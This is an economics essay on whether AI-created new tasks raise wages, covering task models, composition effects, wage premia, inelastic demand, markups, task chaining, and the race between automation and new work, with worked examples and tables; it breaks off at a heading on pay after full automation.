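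That exception is the case in which new tasks lowered the wage. Suppose instead that customers always spend half their money on each industry's products. If the new tasks carry a surplus of 30%, a technology that cuts industry 1's costs by 1% also raises that industry's labour share from 40% to about 42%. Labour then receives 42% of one half of spending and 70% of the other, which is 56% of all income, up from 55%. Output rises by 0.5%, so the wage rises by about 2.3%.

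The table compares these two cases with what happens when capital is elastic. The technology is the same in every row, and the two industries start out equal in size.

| Prices and spending | Capital | Wage | Return to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| World prices fixed | Fixed | −1.0% | +2.3% |
| Spending shares fixed | Fixed | +2.3% | −1.7% |
| Spending shares fixed | Elastic | +0.9% | 0 |
| World prices fixed | Elastic | +2.5% | 0 |

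In the last row, industry 1 no longer has to take capital from industry 2. It passes its whole cost saving to workers, and industry 2, whose costs rise by 1.75%, closes down. The gain in the third row is smaller than in the second because new tasks reduce the need for machines. When capital is fixed, this lowers its return and workers get the difference, but when capital is elastic, firms buy fewer machines instead.

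The cases between fixed prices and fixed spending shares depend on η, the elasticity of substitution between industries, which measures how readily customers switch between industries' products as relative prices change. With capital fixed and λ equal to 1, the wage in this example falls only if η is above about 26. With λ at 0.5, the threshold is still about 24. Acemoglu and colleagues set η at 0.3 for the broad industries of the American economy. New tasks will therefore lower wages in this way only where customers see a country's products as nearly identical to its competitors'.

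### The composition effect

Task models can describe the same loss in their own terms. When Acemoglu and Restrepo move from one industry to several, they add a third force to the two that guaranteed a gain:

change in total pay = productivity effect + reinstatement effect + composition effect

The reinstatement effect is the gain in labour's share of the industry that gets the new tasks. The composition effect arises when industries with different labour shares grow at different rates. It is negative if activity moves towards industries that spend less of their income on workers.

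In the first row of the table, industry 1 grows from 50% to about 56.5% of the economy. The productivity effect adds 0.5% to total pay and the reinstatement effect adds 1.8%, but the composition effect subtracts 3.3%, so total pay falls by 1%. The overall labour share drops from 55% to about 54%, although it rises in industry 1 and stays the same in industry 2. The paper's decomposition therefore allows an exception to the "always" in its summary.

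The composition effect helped workers in the best-known historical example. In the second half of the nineteenth century, American farms replaced manual labour with horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, and labour's share of farm income fell from 33% in about 1850 to 17% in 1870. Agriculture was then about a third of the economy. But activity moved to manufacturing and other industry, which was much more labour-intensive, and labour's share there rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute that rise to new factory jobs.

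Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the effect on total pay has been small since the Second World War, even as the economy shifted from manufacturing to services, because the two sectors have similar labour shares. Their data cover 43 private industries up to 1987 and 61 afterwards, and the effect was small in both periods. Lecture slides from the International Economic Association, IEA (2025), suggest that recent shifts between sectors have, if anything, favoured workers. The labour share fell steeply in manufacturing, retail and wholesale between 1980 and 2020, but movement between sectors made the fall smaller in the economy as a whole.

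AI could break this pattern, since the industries that build and run it use a lot of equipment. But the conditions for a fall in wages are hard to meet at the same time. Companies sell the same AI tools in many countries, so costs fall everywhere and world prices fall with them, which is the situation Krugman described. A country too small to affect world prices can also usually borrow abroad, which makes its supply of capital elastic.

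The danger is therefore greatest in the first few years, while companies are still building data centres and power stations. In Yango's simulation, investment in AI similarly displaced other investment at first. The problem could last longer if a country cannot import the scarce input, such as land or connections to the electricity grid. It matters less for health care and education, the industries that Acemoglu and colleagues, in their Hamilton Project paper, most want governments to target, because both rely heavily on labour.

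### When new work replaces better-paid work

The second way for new tasks to lower wages requires only that some workers earn a wage premium, perhaps because they have a strong union or their employer shares profits with staff. It does not depend on fixed capital or world prices.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 20 earn $40 an hour in an established industry and 80 earn $20 elsewhere, so the average wage is $24. A new industry then creates tasks that pay $22 and attracts half of the established industry's customers. Ten workers lose their $40 jobs and take the new ones. The average wage falls 7.5%, to $22.20.

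The new tasks pay 10% more than the ordinary wage, and no machine has replaced anyone. In a competitive labour market, a new industry can attract customers only by being better or more efficient. Where some workers earn a premium, it can also attract them by paying lower wages.

Lower prices might make up for the loss. If the new industry is as efficient as the old one, its labour costs $18 less for each hour of work, or $180 in all. If it passes the full saving on to customers, and all its customers are workers, they save $1.80 each on average. That exactly cancels the fall in average pay, although the ten displaced workers are still worse off and everyone else is better off.

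But the new industry can be less efficient and still win the customers. Suppose it needs 15 people to do what ten did before. Its wage bill is still lower, at $330 instead of $400. The five extra workers come from $20 jobs. Average pay is now $22.30, and even if customers receive the whole $70 saving, workers end up with the equivalent of $23 on average, a dollar less than they started with, because the economy has lost what the five extra workers used to produce.

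A new industry can also raise the average wage. If it pays $40 and hires ten people from $20 jobs, the average rises to $26. Railways did something like this in nineteenth-century Britain. Acemoglu and colleagues say the railways paid more than the average wage, and count them among the new sources of work that finally allowed British wages to grow.

Ride-hailing looks more like the unfavourable case, because drivers' relative pay fell. Yet the handbook chapter lists ride-sharing and delivery jobs as examples of new tasks, which by its argument should raise the pay of those who do them. Ride-hailing removed the need for a taxi medallion, a permit that some cities issued in limited numbers. This is imperfect evidence of a lost wage premium, because much of a medallion's value probably went to its owner, who was often not the driver.

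Handloom weavers in early nineteenth-century Britain are a more extreme example of workers losing a good trade to a new industry. Their earnings fell by two-thirds, while the textile mills hired mainly children and unmarried women for low-paid work. Power looms were automation, so this case involves more than new tasks, but it shows how little a new industry's demand for workers may help the people whose trade it replaces.

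For AI, this condition seems more realistic than fixed world prices. A new company built around AI tools has no old pay agreements to honour, and it may compete with established newspapers, banks or insurers that do. New work pays only about 1.8% more than comparable older work, so anyone who loses a larger premium is likely to end up worse off. The loss can begin as soon as customers switch and may last for the rest of a person's career. It also adds to the losses from firms deliberately automating their best-paid jobs.

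### When customers buy little more

The third problem arises even when labour markets are competitive and capital is elastic. It depends on what happens to the price of the innovating industry's product. The handbook chapter's wage equation for several industries, leaving out competition between groups for tasks, is

percentage change in w_g = (1/λ) × [change in Y + T_g + (λ − η) × P_g]

Here T_g is the net change in the group's share of tasks, after allowing for new tasks diluting old ones. P_g is the change in the relative prices of the industries where the group works, weighted by the share of its pay that comes from each. A one-industry model lacks the last term.

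When an industry's price falls by 1%, customers buy η% more, so the industry needs more workers. But a worker at the same wage is now more expensive relative to what the industry sells, so firms use λ% less labour for each unit. The chapter sets λ at 0.5, an estimate from Danish manufacturing, and η at 0.3, a standard value in research on how economies shift between sectors. With these values, the second effect is stronger, and each 1% fall in price lowers the wage by 0.4%, everything else equal.

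The next table applies the equation to workers who are tied to one small industry and receive 10% more tasks. Labour is 60% of the industry's costs. The surplus, π, measures how cheap the new tasks are. A new task costs about a quarter less than the industry's average task when π is 30%, and a little under half as much as the average task when π is 100%.

| Elasticity between industries (η) | Surplus of 30% | Surplus of 60% | Surplus of 100% |
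|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +11.0% | +2.0% | −10.0% |
| 0.3 | +7.2% | +3.9% | −0.5% |
| 1 | +5.0% | +5.0% | +5.0% |
| 2 | +4.1% | +5.4% | +7.1% |

When η is below 1, the workers who get the new tasks gain less as those tasks become more valuable. At η = 0.3 and a surplus of 30%, the industry's price rises because higher pay outweighs the saving. At a surplus of 60%, the price falls by 1.3%, which trims the wage gain from 4.4% to 3.9%. At 100%, the price falls by 6.3%, which turns a gain of 2% into a small loss. Very cheap new tasks let the industry meet demand with less of the old work, and customers do not buy enough extra output to make up the difference.

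The lost gain goes to people outside the industry, who pay less for its products. If the industry makes up 1% of the economy, a surplus of 100% raises the average wage by about 0.1%. Each person gains little, but the total gain is much larger than the loss to the industry's own workers. Workers elsewhere also benefit from the price term, since their products become relatively more expensive. This Baumol effect helps explain why pay rises in work such as nursing, where productivity grows slowly.

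Losses would be smaller in practice, because some workers would leave the industry. If workers could move freely, pay would rise by the same small amount everywhere. In American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and colleagues find that automation's effects through industry prices had little effect on the relative pay of different groups, because growing industries employed much the same mix of people as the rest. But most of their 500 demographic groups are spread over many industries, so a method like this will miss much of the damage to people whose skills are useful in only one.

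### How markups change the result

All these calculations assume that firms pass their savings on to customers, but a firm that faces little competition can raise its markup instead of cutting its price. In the multi-industry equation, a higher markup directly reduces demand for the industry's workers, because the firm sells less than it would at a competitive price.

In the table's example with η at 0.3 and a surplus of 60%, the new tasks cut the industry's costs by 3.6%. If firms raise their markups by the same 3.6%, the workers with the new tasks gain about 1.1% instead of 3.9%. The average wage across the economy does not rise, so everyone else loses slightly. If markups rise by about 5%, the workers with the new tasks gain nothing, and the average wage falls.

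Markups can also make the earlier cases worse. In the example of the new industry paying $22, workers as a whole broke even only because customers received the entire saving. If a firm kept half of it, workers would be worse off by the equivalent of 90 cents an hour on average. This matters for AI because a few companies dominate the industry, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out. Markups can rise quickly and may not fall again unless competitors appear.

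How long inelastic demand will hold down pay depends on the industry. The value of 0.3 comes from research on broad sectors over long periods, so there is no reason to expect demand at that level to become more elastic within a decade or two. Narrower services often face more elastic demand, because customers can switch from a close rival and may find new uses for a service once it is cheaper. Software is a plausible example, but tax preparation probably isn't, because most people need one tax return a year whatever it costs. If AI gave tax preparers valuable new tasks, such as checking every past return for missed deductions, most of the benefit could go to their clients.

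## Whether work divides into tasks as the model assumes

The case for new tasks, like the warning about inelastic demand, treats production as a list of tasks, each of which goes to a person or a machine. Actual jobs are messier. A tax preparer interviews a client, looks up rules, fills in forms and signs the return, and a change in any of these can affect the rest. The task model needs four assumptions:

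1. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, so the cheaper one does all of it.
2. Tasks are separable, so automating one leaves the others as they were.
3. Tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (λ) below 1.
4. Economists can tell a new task from an old task done better.

Every model simplifies, so an assumption can be false and do no harm. It matters if dropping it changes which technologies help workers.

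### Work that people and machines share

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes perfect substitution within a task as a common simplification. Much use of AI doesn't fit this simplification. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, separate automated work, which AI completes without human involvement, from augmented work, in which a person instructs the AI and checks the result. The person doing augmented work keeps the task but does a different part of it.

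When people and machines both contribute to a task, a better machine can raise or lower demand for the workers. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) gives each task its own elasticity, ν, which measures how readily firms swap people for machines within it. A cheaper machine leads firms to use fewer people for each unit of the task, especially when ν is high. It also makes the task cheaper, so firms do more of it, especially when λ is high. The workers gain if λ is above ν and lose if it is below.

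The values that best match their American evidence are 1.7 for ν in routine tasks, 0.9 for ν in non-routine tasks, and 1.2 for λ. With these values, the same improvement in machinery hurts people doing routine tasks and helps people doing non-routine ones. Automation in the task model is the extreme case in which ν is infinite. At lower values, automation differs from better tools only by degree, and a government sorting technologies by type would need to know ν and λ, which nobody knows for a new AI product.

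### Complementary technologies and the people already in the job

Kogan and colleagues also tested what happens to individual workers. They collected breakthrough patents, which are unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, and measured how closely the text of each resembled the tasks of each occupation. They used GPT-4 to sort the tasks into routine and non-routine, then counted a patent as labour-saving if it resembled an occupation's routine tasks and labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones. Finally, they followed workers through American earnings records from 1978 to 2016, comparing people of similar age and past pay whose jobs were more or less exposed to these patents.

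The table shows the effect of moving from typical exposure (the median) to high exposure (the 90th percentile).

| Outcome | Labour-saving | Labour-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation and industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Incumbents' earnings, over five years | −2.2 to −2.9% | −1 to −1.7% |
| Earnings of incumbents in the top 5% for their job | Similar to other incumbents | −4.6% |
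| Entrants' earnings compared with similar incumbents | No clear effect | +2.4 to +4.1% |

Labour-augmenting technologies raised total pay almost entirely by bringing in more workers. Average pay barely moved, because entrants gained while incumbents lost. The losses fell on workers over 35 and on those in the better-paid half of their occupation. For the best-paid 5%, the chance of leaving an employer and suffering a steep fall in earnings rose by 3.8 percentage points, against a base rate of about 17% for all workers. Kogan and colleagues think part of a worker's skill is tied to a particular generation of technology, so workers who had mastered the old technology had the most to lose.

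These losses are relative, because the comparisons remove any gain that a whole industry shares. The researchers found that both kinds of technology raised earnings for other workers in the same industry. When they used earlier breakthroughs in other fields to isolate the causal effect, the average loss to incumbents from augmenting technology was similar in size but no longer distinguishable from zero, while the pattern by age and pay remained.

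*New Frontiers*, which provides some of the best evidence that augmentation raises demand for an occupation's workers, borrowed its method from this research. Both findings can be right if demand rises but newcomers get the gains. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson already class labour-augmenting tools as ambiguous, so the result is consistent with that part of their argument. It is harder to reconcile with their claim that new tasks create only winners, since a new task may also require skills that incumbents lack. But this is an inference, because the study does not isolate new tasks.

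In a set of slides, Kogan and colleagues extend the estimates to AI and project that incumbent workers' pay will fall by 4% over five years. Automation lowers pay by 2.7 points, complementary uses raise it by 5, and the loss of old skills lowers it by 6.2. Office and administrative workers would lose 8.7% and managers 1.9%. The projection leaves out economy-wide gains and assumes that every industry adopts AI at the same rate. It also relies on GPT-4's assessment of what AI can do, which is now well out of date.

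### Workers who learn on the job

The basic task model takes workers' skills as given, but Althoff and Reichardt let people learn on the job and choose occupations by weighing current pay against what the job will teach them. Like the basic model, theirs treats capital and labour as perfect substitutes in any task that machines can do.

AI reduces the value of verbal skills most in this model, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. Knowledge from engineering and architecture degrees gains value, and knowledge from law, politics and philosophy degrees loses it. If everybody adopts AI, current workers gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45% rise in lifetime wages in the moderate scenario. This differs from the 4% loss in the slides mainly because Althoff and Reichardt count economy-wide gains. They too find that outcomes vary most among older workers, some of whom happen to have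 skills that suit the new conditions.

Learning is also a reason to want new tasks to be demanding, apart from any effect on the labour share. In the model, firms decide how workers spend their time and cannot commit to giving them instructive work, so workers cannot accept lower pay in return for more training. When firms simplify a task, they therefore ignore the learning that workers lose. Althoff and Reichardt assume, without testing it, that firms cannot make this commitment, and apprenticeships, in which trainees accept low pay in order to learn, are an obvious exception.

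### Which half of the job goes

The assumption that tasks can be separated fails most clearly in jobs where one person must do all of them. In Autor and Thompson's model, workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise but none above it, and they must be able to do every task that remains in their occupation. The hardest remaining task therefore determines the expertise needed to enter the occupation.

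This is why pay tends to fall when an occupation loses its expert tasks and to rise when it loses its easy ones. In an example from MIT lecture slides, productivity increases in both cases. The ordinary task model does not distinguish between them, because it measures how much work a group loses and not how hard the remaining work is.

When an occupation loses a task, the remaining work can be more or less expert. Proofreaders used to place the proof and the original copy side by side on a reading board, and their work became more expert once they no longer had to do this. Dispatchers' work became less expert when they no longer had to reroute telegraph and submarine cable circuits. Accounting clerks and stock clerks fit the same pattern, since their pay moved in opposite directions as computers took over their routine work.

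Across 303 occupations, a rise in expertise of one standard deviation goes with an 18% rise in relative pay, and a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation goes with a 5% fall in relative employment. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The calculated changes predicted changes in pay over the next four decades. Four occupations, including telephone operators and lathe operators, fit badly because their employment collapsed. The model assumes that some easy work always remains, but little remained in those jobs.

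In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply the argument to AI, which they expect to make some occupations easier to enter and others harder.

The expertise results suggest that new tasks raise an occupation's relative pay only if they are expert enough. When new tasks make up 10% of an occupation's list and are as expert as the old ones, relative pay is about 5.5% higher. Less expert tasks lower the occupation's average expertise, which lowers pay. The regression estimates imply that the two effects cancel when the new tasks are a little over two standard deviations less expert than the old ones, roughly the gap between electricians and baggage porters. This break-even point is imprecise, but expertise varies far more across individual tasks than across occupations, and many tasks could fall below it.

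### When automating one task changes the next

Automation can also change how well people do their remaining tasks. NUSEconDigest's *How Does Automation Affect Worker Productivity?* (2025) describes an experiment that the economists Jie Gong and I.P.L. Png ran with supermarket cashiers in Singapore. Gong and Png rotated them between ordinary checkouts and ones where customers paid at a kiosk and cashiers only scanned. According to *Automation Enables Specialization*, cashiers who scanned faster at ordinary checkouts took longer to collect payment. Without payments to handle, they put more effort into scanning and became more productive.

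*Workflows and Automation* argues the opposite about jobs in which doing one task is practice for another. Workers in these jobs may keep doing some tasks that machines could do, because the practice makes them better at their other tasks. Automating the first few of these linked tasks adds little output, and automating the rest adds much more.

Demirer and colleagues study a third link between tasks, which is their order. Suppose an analyst runs an analysis and then drafts a report on it:

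- The analyst needs 30 minutes for the analysis. AI gets it right half the time, and each check takes 20 minutes, so repeating it until it is right takes 40 minutes on average. The analyst should do it.
- The analyst needs an hour for the draft. AI gets it right 80% of the time, and each check takes 10 minutes, for an average of 12.5 minutes. AI should do it.

Dividing the work this way takes 42.5 minutes. If AI does both steps in one go, the analyst checks only the finished report. The success rate falls to 40%, but the average time also falls, to 25 minutes. AI then does the analysis even though the analyst is better at it, which the ordinary model does not allow.

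The takeover would also be sudden. As long as AI gets the analysis right less than about 29% of the time, improvements don't change who does what. Just above 29%, AI takes over the step from the analyst, even though its work would still need 68 minutes of checking if it did only that step.

To test this, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do, records of what people use Anthropic's AI for, and the order of steps in documented business processes. The steps that AI performs are next to each other far more often than would happen by chance. Of two similar steps, the one whose neighbours are done by AI is more likely to be done by AI too, and AI does less where the steps that suit it are scattered. The researchers repeated the tests on whole occupations, using a language model to supply the order of tasks. Neighbouring steps may share features that the ratings miss, so the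 results are consistent with chaining but do not prove it. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) notes that there is still little direct evidence of how AI regroups tasks within real projects.

### Evidence from firms and from two centuries of patents

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested separability inside firms between 2010 and 2023. They used online CVs to find employees who build AI tools, had a language model extract what the tools were for, and matched each use to job tasks. AI was cheaper to adopt for firms that already recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which helped the researchers separate AI's effects from other reasons for a firm's growth.

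They found both the loss that the task model predicts and an offset that it usually leaves out. When an occupation's average exposure to AI rose by one standard deviation, its share of the firm's employment fell by about 14.5% over five years. When exposure became one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%, since workers could put more effort into their other tasks. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster. Overall, the best-paid and most exposed jobs slightly increased their share of total employment. The data stop in 2023, so they exclude almost all use of generative AI, which can do a much wider range of tasks and may leave fewer for workers to move to.

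The same two effects appear in the long run. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared patents with the tasks of American occupations from the mid-nineteenth century onwards. Occupations with higher average exposure lost employment, and those whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks lost less. This pattern did not hold from 1880 to 1920, when the census changed its definitions of occupations. A language model wrote the task lists for each decade back to 1850, so the early lists may reflect some later knowledge.

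They also found that the effect of a type of technology can change over time. Inventions close to cognitive tasks were associated with rising employment before the computer era and falling employment after the 1960s. They expect AI to reverse the twentieth-century pattern by favouring jobs that pay less, need less education and employ more men. That forecast assumes that AI mainly takes over cognitive work that needs little experience.

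### Complements and bottlenecks

The preference for new tasks over better tools depends heavily on λ. Acemoglu and colleagues use 0.5, while Kogan and colleagues estimate 1.2. The table shows the results of using each value in the handbook's wage equation, assuming that the group is too small to affect total output and that groups do not compete for tasks.

| Change for the group | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
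|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more productive in existing tasks | −10% | 0 | +1.7% |
| 10% more tasks | +20% | +10% | +8.3% |
| 10% of tasks automated | −20% | −10% | −8.3% |

When λ is 0.5, new tasks outperform better tools by 30 percentage points. When λ is 1.2, the lead shrinks to under seven points, and better tools help the workers who use them. New tasks keep their lead until λ reaches 2. Better machines raise the labour share only when λ is below 1.

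In their slides, Kogan and colleagues also put the elasticity between industries at 1.9, far above the 0.3 in the handbook chapter. Combined with their value of λ, that elasticity would reverse the problem of inelastic demand, and each 1% fall in an industry's price would raise its workers' pay by about 0.6%. Each set of numbers depends on the rest of the model that produced it, and neither measures AI. The evidence leaves open whether λ is above or below 1.

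Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, offer a rival model in which AI automates no tasks. In one version, workers need specialised knowledge to use AI, and advances in AI widen the range of tasks where that knowledge is useful. When more people have the knowledge, output rises more and inequality rises less. In the other version, AI tools change which tasks people can do with their existing skills, and workers move to whichever tasks pay best. Output then depends mostly on the tasks with few workers, which become bottlenecks, while inequality depends on how far workers crowd into a few tasks.

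An example with λ at 0.5 shows how much a bottleneck can matter. Suppose production needs three equally important tasks, with 45 people on one, 45 on another and 10 on the last. If a tool makes one of the larger groups 20% more productive, output rises by less than 3%. If a tool instead lets five people from each larger group move to the understaffed task, output rises by 44%. The original ten specialists lose nearly half their pay, while those who stay in the other tasks earn 2.6 times as much as before.

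That second tool is expertise-levelling, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson call ambiguous. In this example it does more for workers as a whole than almost any new task could. A government that accepts the task model's assumption that tasks are complements has reason to look for bottlenecks as well as new work.

### A new task or an old one done better

Autor and Thompson had to decide what counts as a new task when they compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, because the two sets use different words for the same work. They used software to measure how close the descriptions were in meaning, and counted two tasks as the same if they were close enough. They chose the cut-off after checking 600 proposed matches by hand.

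For file clerks, the method counts operating a keypunch to put data on cards as a task that disappeared, and typing data into a computer as a new one. Someone else could reasonably call both tasks "entering data" and conclude that the clerks kept their task and got a better machine. The choice of label matters a lot when λ is 0.5, because a tool that makes workers 10% more productive lowers their pay by 10%, while adding 10% more tasks raises it by 20%. When λ is 1.2, both raise pay.

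If the typing was a new task, it probably lowered the clerks' relative pay. It made up about 5% of their listed tasks in 2018 and required far less expertise than the rest. By Autor and Thompson's estimates, the extra task would have raised relative pay by about 3%, and the fall in average expertise would have lowered it by about 7%.

Occupations that added more tasks also gained more new titles in the census index, a separate source, which gives their measure some support. But renaming a job could add both a "new" task and a "new" title, so the agreement does not rule out relabelling.

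### The defence: an accounting device that fits

Defenders of the task model can reply that it was meant to track how much of the economy's work each group of workers does, not to describe a cashier's day. On this view, the details above are different reasons why that amount changes. Work on some rival models supports this reply. Demirer and colleagues show that, with further assumptions, their chains of steps add up to the same kind of economy-wide equation that task models use. Hampole and colleagues show that their two measures, average and concentrated exposure, also arise in an earlier model by Acemoglu and Restrepo.

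Another strength of the model is that it explains something older models struggled with. Lecture slides by Autor introduce the model by noting that real pay fell after 1980 among American workers without degrees, even as these workers became scarcer relative to graduates.

The task model fits the data well. Its measures of automation and new tasks account for nearly 80% of the differences in pay changes across 500 demographic groups. Autor and Thompson's regressions compare the task and expertise models more directly, since they test task counts and expertise on the same occupations. Without other controls, changes in the number of tasks account for about 8% of the differences in pay growth, and changes in expertise for about 3.5%. Each still matters when both are in the regression, so the expertise model adds to the task model rather than replacing it. This comparison leaves out bottlenecks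 and learning.

The 80% and 8% figures are not comparable, because averaging over demographic groups removes much of the variation between jobs, and the measure of automation was built from falls in industries' labour shares. If chained steps and independent tasks lead to the same economy-wide equation, we also cannot tell from a good fit which assumption is true.

The defence is therefore more useful for explaining past wages than for choosing future technologies. The new tasks that Ethernet gave electricians can be seen in the accounts after the cables were installed and the electricians paid. An official deciding whether to fund an AI tool has to predict its effect, which depends partly on whether the remaining work is the part of the job that requires expertise and whether the people now doing the job can learn the new part.

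## Whether new tasks can keep pace with automation

Even a well-chosen new task helps workers only until machines can do it. Over several decades, pay and the labour share depend on how fast new tasks arrive and how fast machines take over old ones. In *The Race between man and machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) asked what would keep the two rates equal.

### Two moving frontiers

Their model uses the line of tasks introduced earlier, ordered by complexity. Machines do the tasks up to I, the automation frontier, and people do those from I to N, the most complex task invented so far.

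Acemoglu and Restrepo then let I and N change over time. People's productivity rises by a constant percentage with each step up in complexity, while machines are equally productive in every task, so people have their greatest advantage over machines in the newest tasks. Inventors raise I by working out how to automate a task, and raise N by devising a more complex task that replaces the simplest one still in use. Households save, so the stock of machines grows along with output.

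When λ is 1, the labour share equals N − I, so it stays constant only if the new-task frontier N and the automation frontier I advance at the same speed. If the share starts at 60% and each frontier moves by 0.02 a year (2% of the task range), it stays at 60%, although every task now in use will have disappeared within fifty years. If automation speeds up to 2.5% a year while new tasks still arrive at 2%, the share falls by half a percentage point a year and reaches 50% after two decades.

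Wages also grow when the frontiers move together. Write people's productivity in task i as e^(a × i), and let Δ be the speed of both frontiers. Then

growth of output per hour = growth of the average wage = a × Δ

With a equal to 1 and Δ equal to 2%, wages grow by 2% a year indefinitely. This is balanced growth, in which pay keeps up with output even though automation never stops. Workers perform each task for a fixed time equal to the labour share divided by Δ, which is 30 years in this example.

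### Why cheap labour attracts new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo write that there is "no necessity" for inventors to automate old tasks and create new ones at the same speed, but they describe a force that pushes the two speeds together. Automation raises productivity by more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what it produces. This makes creating new tasks for people a better investment and further automation a worse one.

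Suppose people do a task for $10 that a machine could do for $7, so automating it saves $3. An inventor could instead replace a task that a machine does for $7 with a new one that people would do for $5, but that saves only $2, so inventors choose automation. Once automation has made labour 10% cheaper relative to machines, automating saves only $2 and creating the new task saves $2.50, so inventors switch. The two options are equally profitable when labour is about 7% cheaper than at the start, and the economy settles near that point.

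The force restores balance, but it may not restore the old labour share. If a discovery permanently doubles the productivity of automation research, labour in this example has to become 16% cheaper before new tasks are as attractive as automation. The economy then returns to steady growth, but workers receive a smaller share of income. A one-off burst of automation is less serious because the economy can return to its earlier position.

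The mechanism works only if people start with the advantage in every new task, since firms would otherwise give the task straight to a machine. Inventors must also respond to prices, so that cheap labour changes what they work on. If machines are cheap enough relative to labour in the long run, firms in the 2018 model end up automating everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) similarly argues that in all the standard models of automation and growth, the labour share falls towards zero if automation advances far enough.

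### The record since the Industrial Revolution

For much of the twentieth century, new tasks kept pace with automation. Acemoglu and colleagues report in their Hamilton Project paper that the American labour share rose over the first eight decades of the century, even as factories and offices mechanised. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* estimates that between 1947 and 1987 automation reduced the demand for labour by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%.

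From 1987 to 2017, new tasks no longer kept pace with automation. Automation reduced labour demand by 0.70% a year, while new tasks raised it by 0.35%. Over thirty years, that gap reduces labour demand by about 10%. Labour's share of national income fell by about the same proportion between 1981 and 2016, from 58% to 52%. In manufacturing it fell much further, from 74% to 46%.

The match between the two figures is not independent evidence. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred automation from falls in industries' labour shares, and new tasks from rises, after allowing for changes in wages and the price of capital. A fall caused by market power or weaker unions would therefore look like automation in their data.

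Taken at face value, though, the estimates count against the self-correcting force. Automation sped up and labour became cheaper relative to output, which should have led inventors to turn to new tasks, but the contribution of new tasks shrank by a quarter. Automation may have become permanently easier, in which case labour's share should eventually level off at a lower value. Or the response to cheap labour may take longer than forty years. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that inventors are not responding to prices as the model assumes, partly because AI researchers see building machines that exceed all human abilities as their highest goal.

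The three economists also point out that rich countries, which automate more, have higher labour shares. In 2020 the share was 60.5% in Northern America and 43.4% in Northern Africa. This shows that automation doesn't necessarily reduce the share, but the comparison is rough. Many more people in poorer countries work for themselves, which makes the labour share harder to measure there.

Britain's Industrial Revolution is the usual example of wages recovering after automation. Spinning machines at first helped weavers, because they made yarn cheap and people were still needed to weave it. After 1815, factories quickly replaced the small weaving workshops, and weavers' earnings collapsed. Wages across the economy eventually grew again, which Acemoglu and colleagues credit mainly to new tasks in engineering, the railways, and clerical and accounting work. The economic historian Robert Allen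 estimated that output per worker rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840 while real wages stagnated. Because those forty years span a working lifetime, the recovery came too late for most of the people who had lost their trade.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* is more optimistic about the same two centuries. Mechanisation removed most American farm jobs, yet real income per worker is now about 25 times what it was in the late eighteenth century. The article puts labour's share of national income at still about two-thirds, which is higher than most of the official measures, but the rise in living standards doesn't depend on that figure.

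Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, estimate that 87% of total factor productivity growth in American private business from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating further tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon stops helping, because the tasks people still do limit total output. A country that kept the labour share up by halting automation would therefore give up most of its growth. For new tasks to keep pace with automation, they have to be created faster.

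### When AI learns the new tasks too

The most serious objection to relying on new tasks concerns the first of the model's two conditions. Power looms and industrial robots could do only what their designers built them for, so a new task could not be automated until somebody designed a machine for it. An AI system that learns from examples or instructions might learn the task almost as soon as people do.

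In the balanced-growth example, a task stays with people for 30 years and new tasks arrive at 2% of the line a year, so the labour share is 60%. If AI learns each task after five years, the share settles at 10%. New tasks would have to arrive six times as fast to bring it back to 60%. If AI learns each task immediately, the labour share is zero however quickly new tasks arrive.

Wages need not fall in the five-year case. Once labour's share of output has settled at 10%, wages again grow as fast as new tasks arrive, because each new task is more valuable than the last. Workers end up with a smaller share of a much larger output. If AI learns new tasks immediately, those tasks no longer support wages, which then depend on what it costs a machine to do the same work.

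There is a good argument that AI will be able to do new tasks soon after they appear. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* quotes a passage from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) that describes new tasks as new combinations of very old ones. Writing prompts for AI systems, for example, is a recent job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer, judging it and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI existed. A machine that can do each of them and combine them needs no time to learn the new job.

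Nottingham adds an argument about incentives, which came from a conversation with the economist Phil Trammell. If any kind of work keeps paying people well, including a new task, inventors have a reason to automate it, and doing so will end the high pay. This is the self-correcting force of the 2018 model working in the opposite direction.

Evidence from firms suggests a longer delay before new tasks are automated. In the conference slides *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues model AI as something firms train on data their own workers generate. In such a model, a task nobody has done yet is hard to automate because there is no data to train the AI on. They estimated the model using outcomes in occupations exposed to AI and found that people and AI strongly complement each other.

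They then simulated twenty years of extreme progress, in which adoption costs fell by 90%, exposure to AI rose ninefold, and data went out of date 90% more slowly. Long-run unemployment stayed below 6.5% because workers retrained. The result depends on relationships estimated from earlier, weaker AI, and unemployment can be low even when pay is poor.

### Pay after full automation

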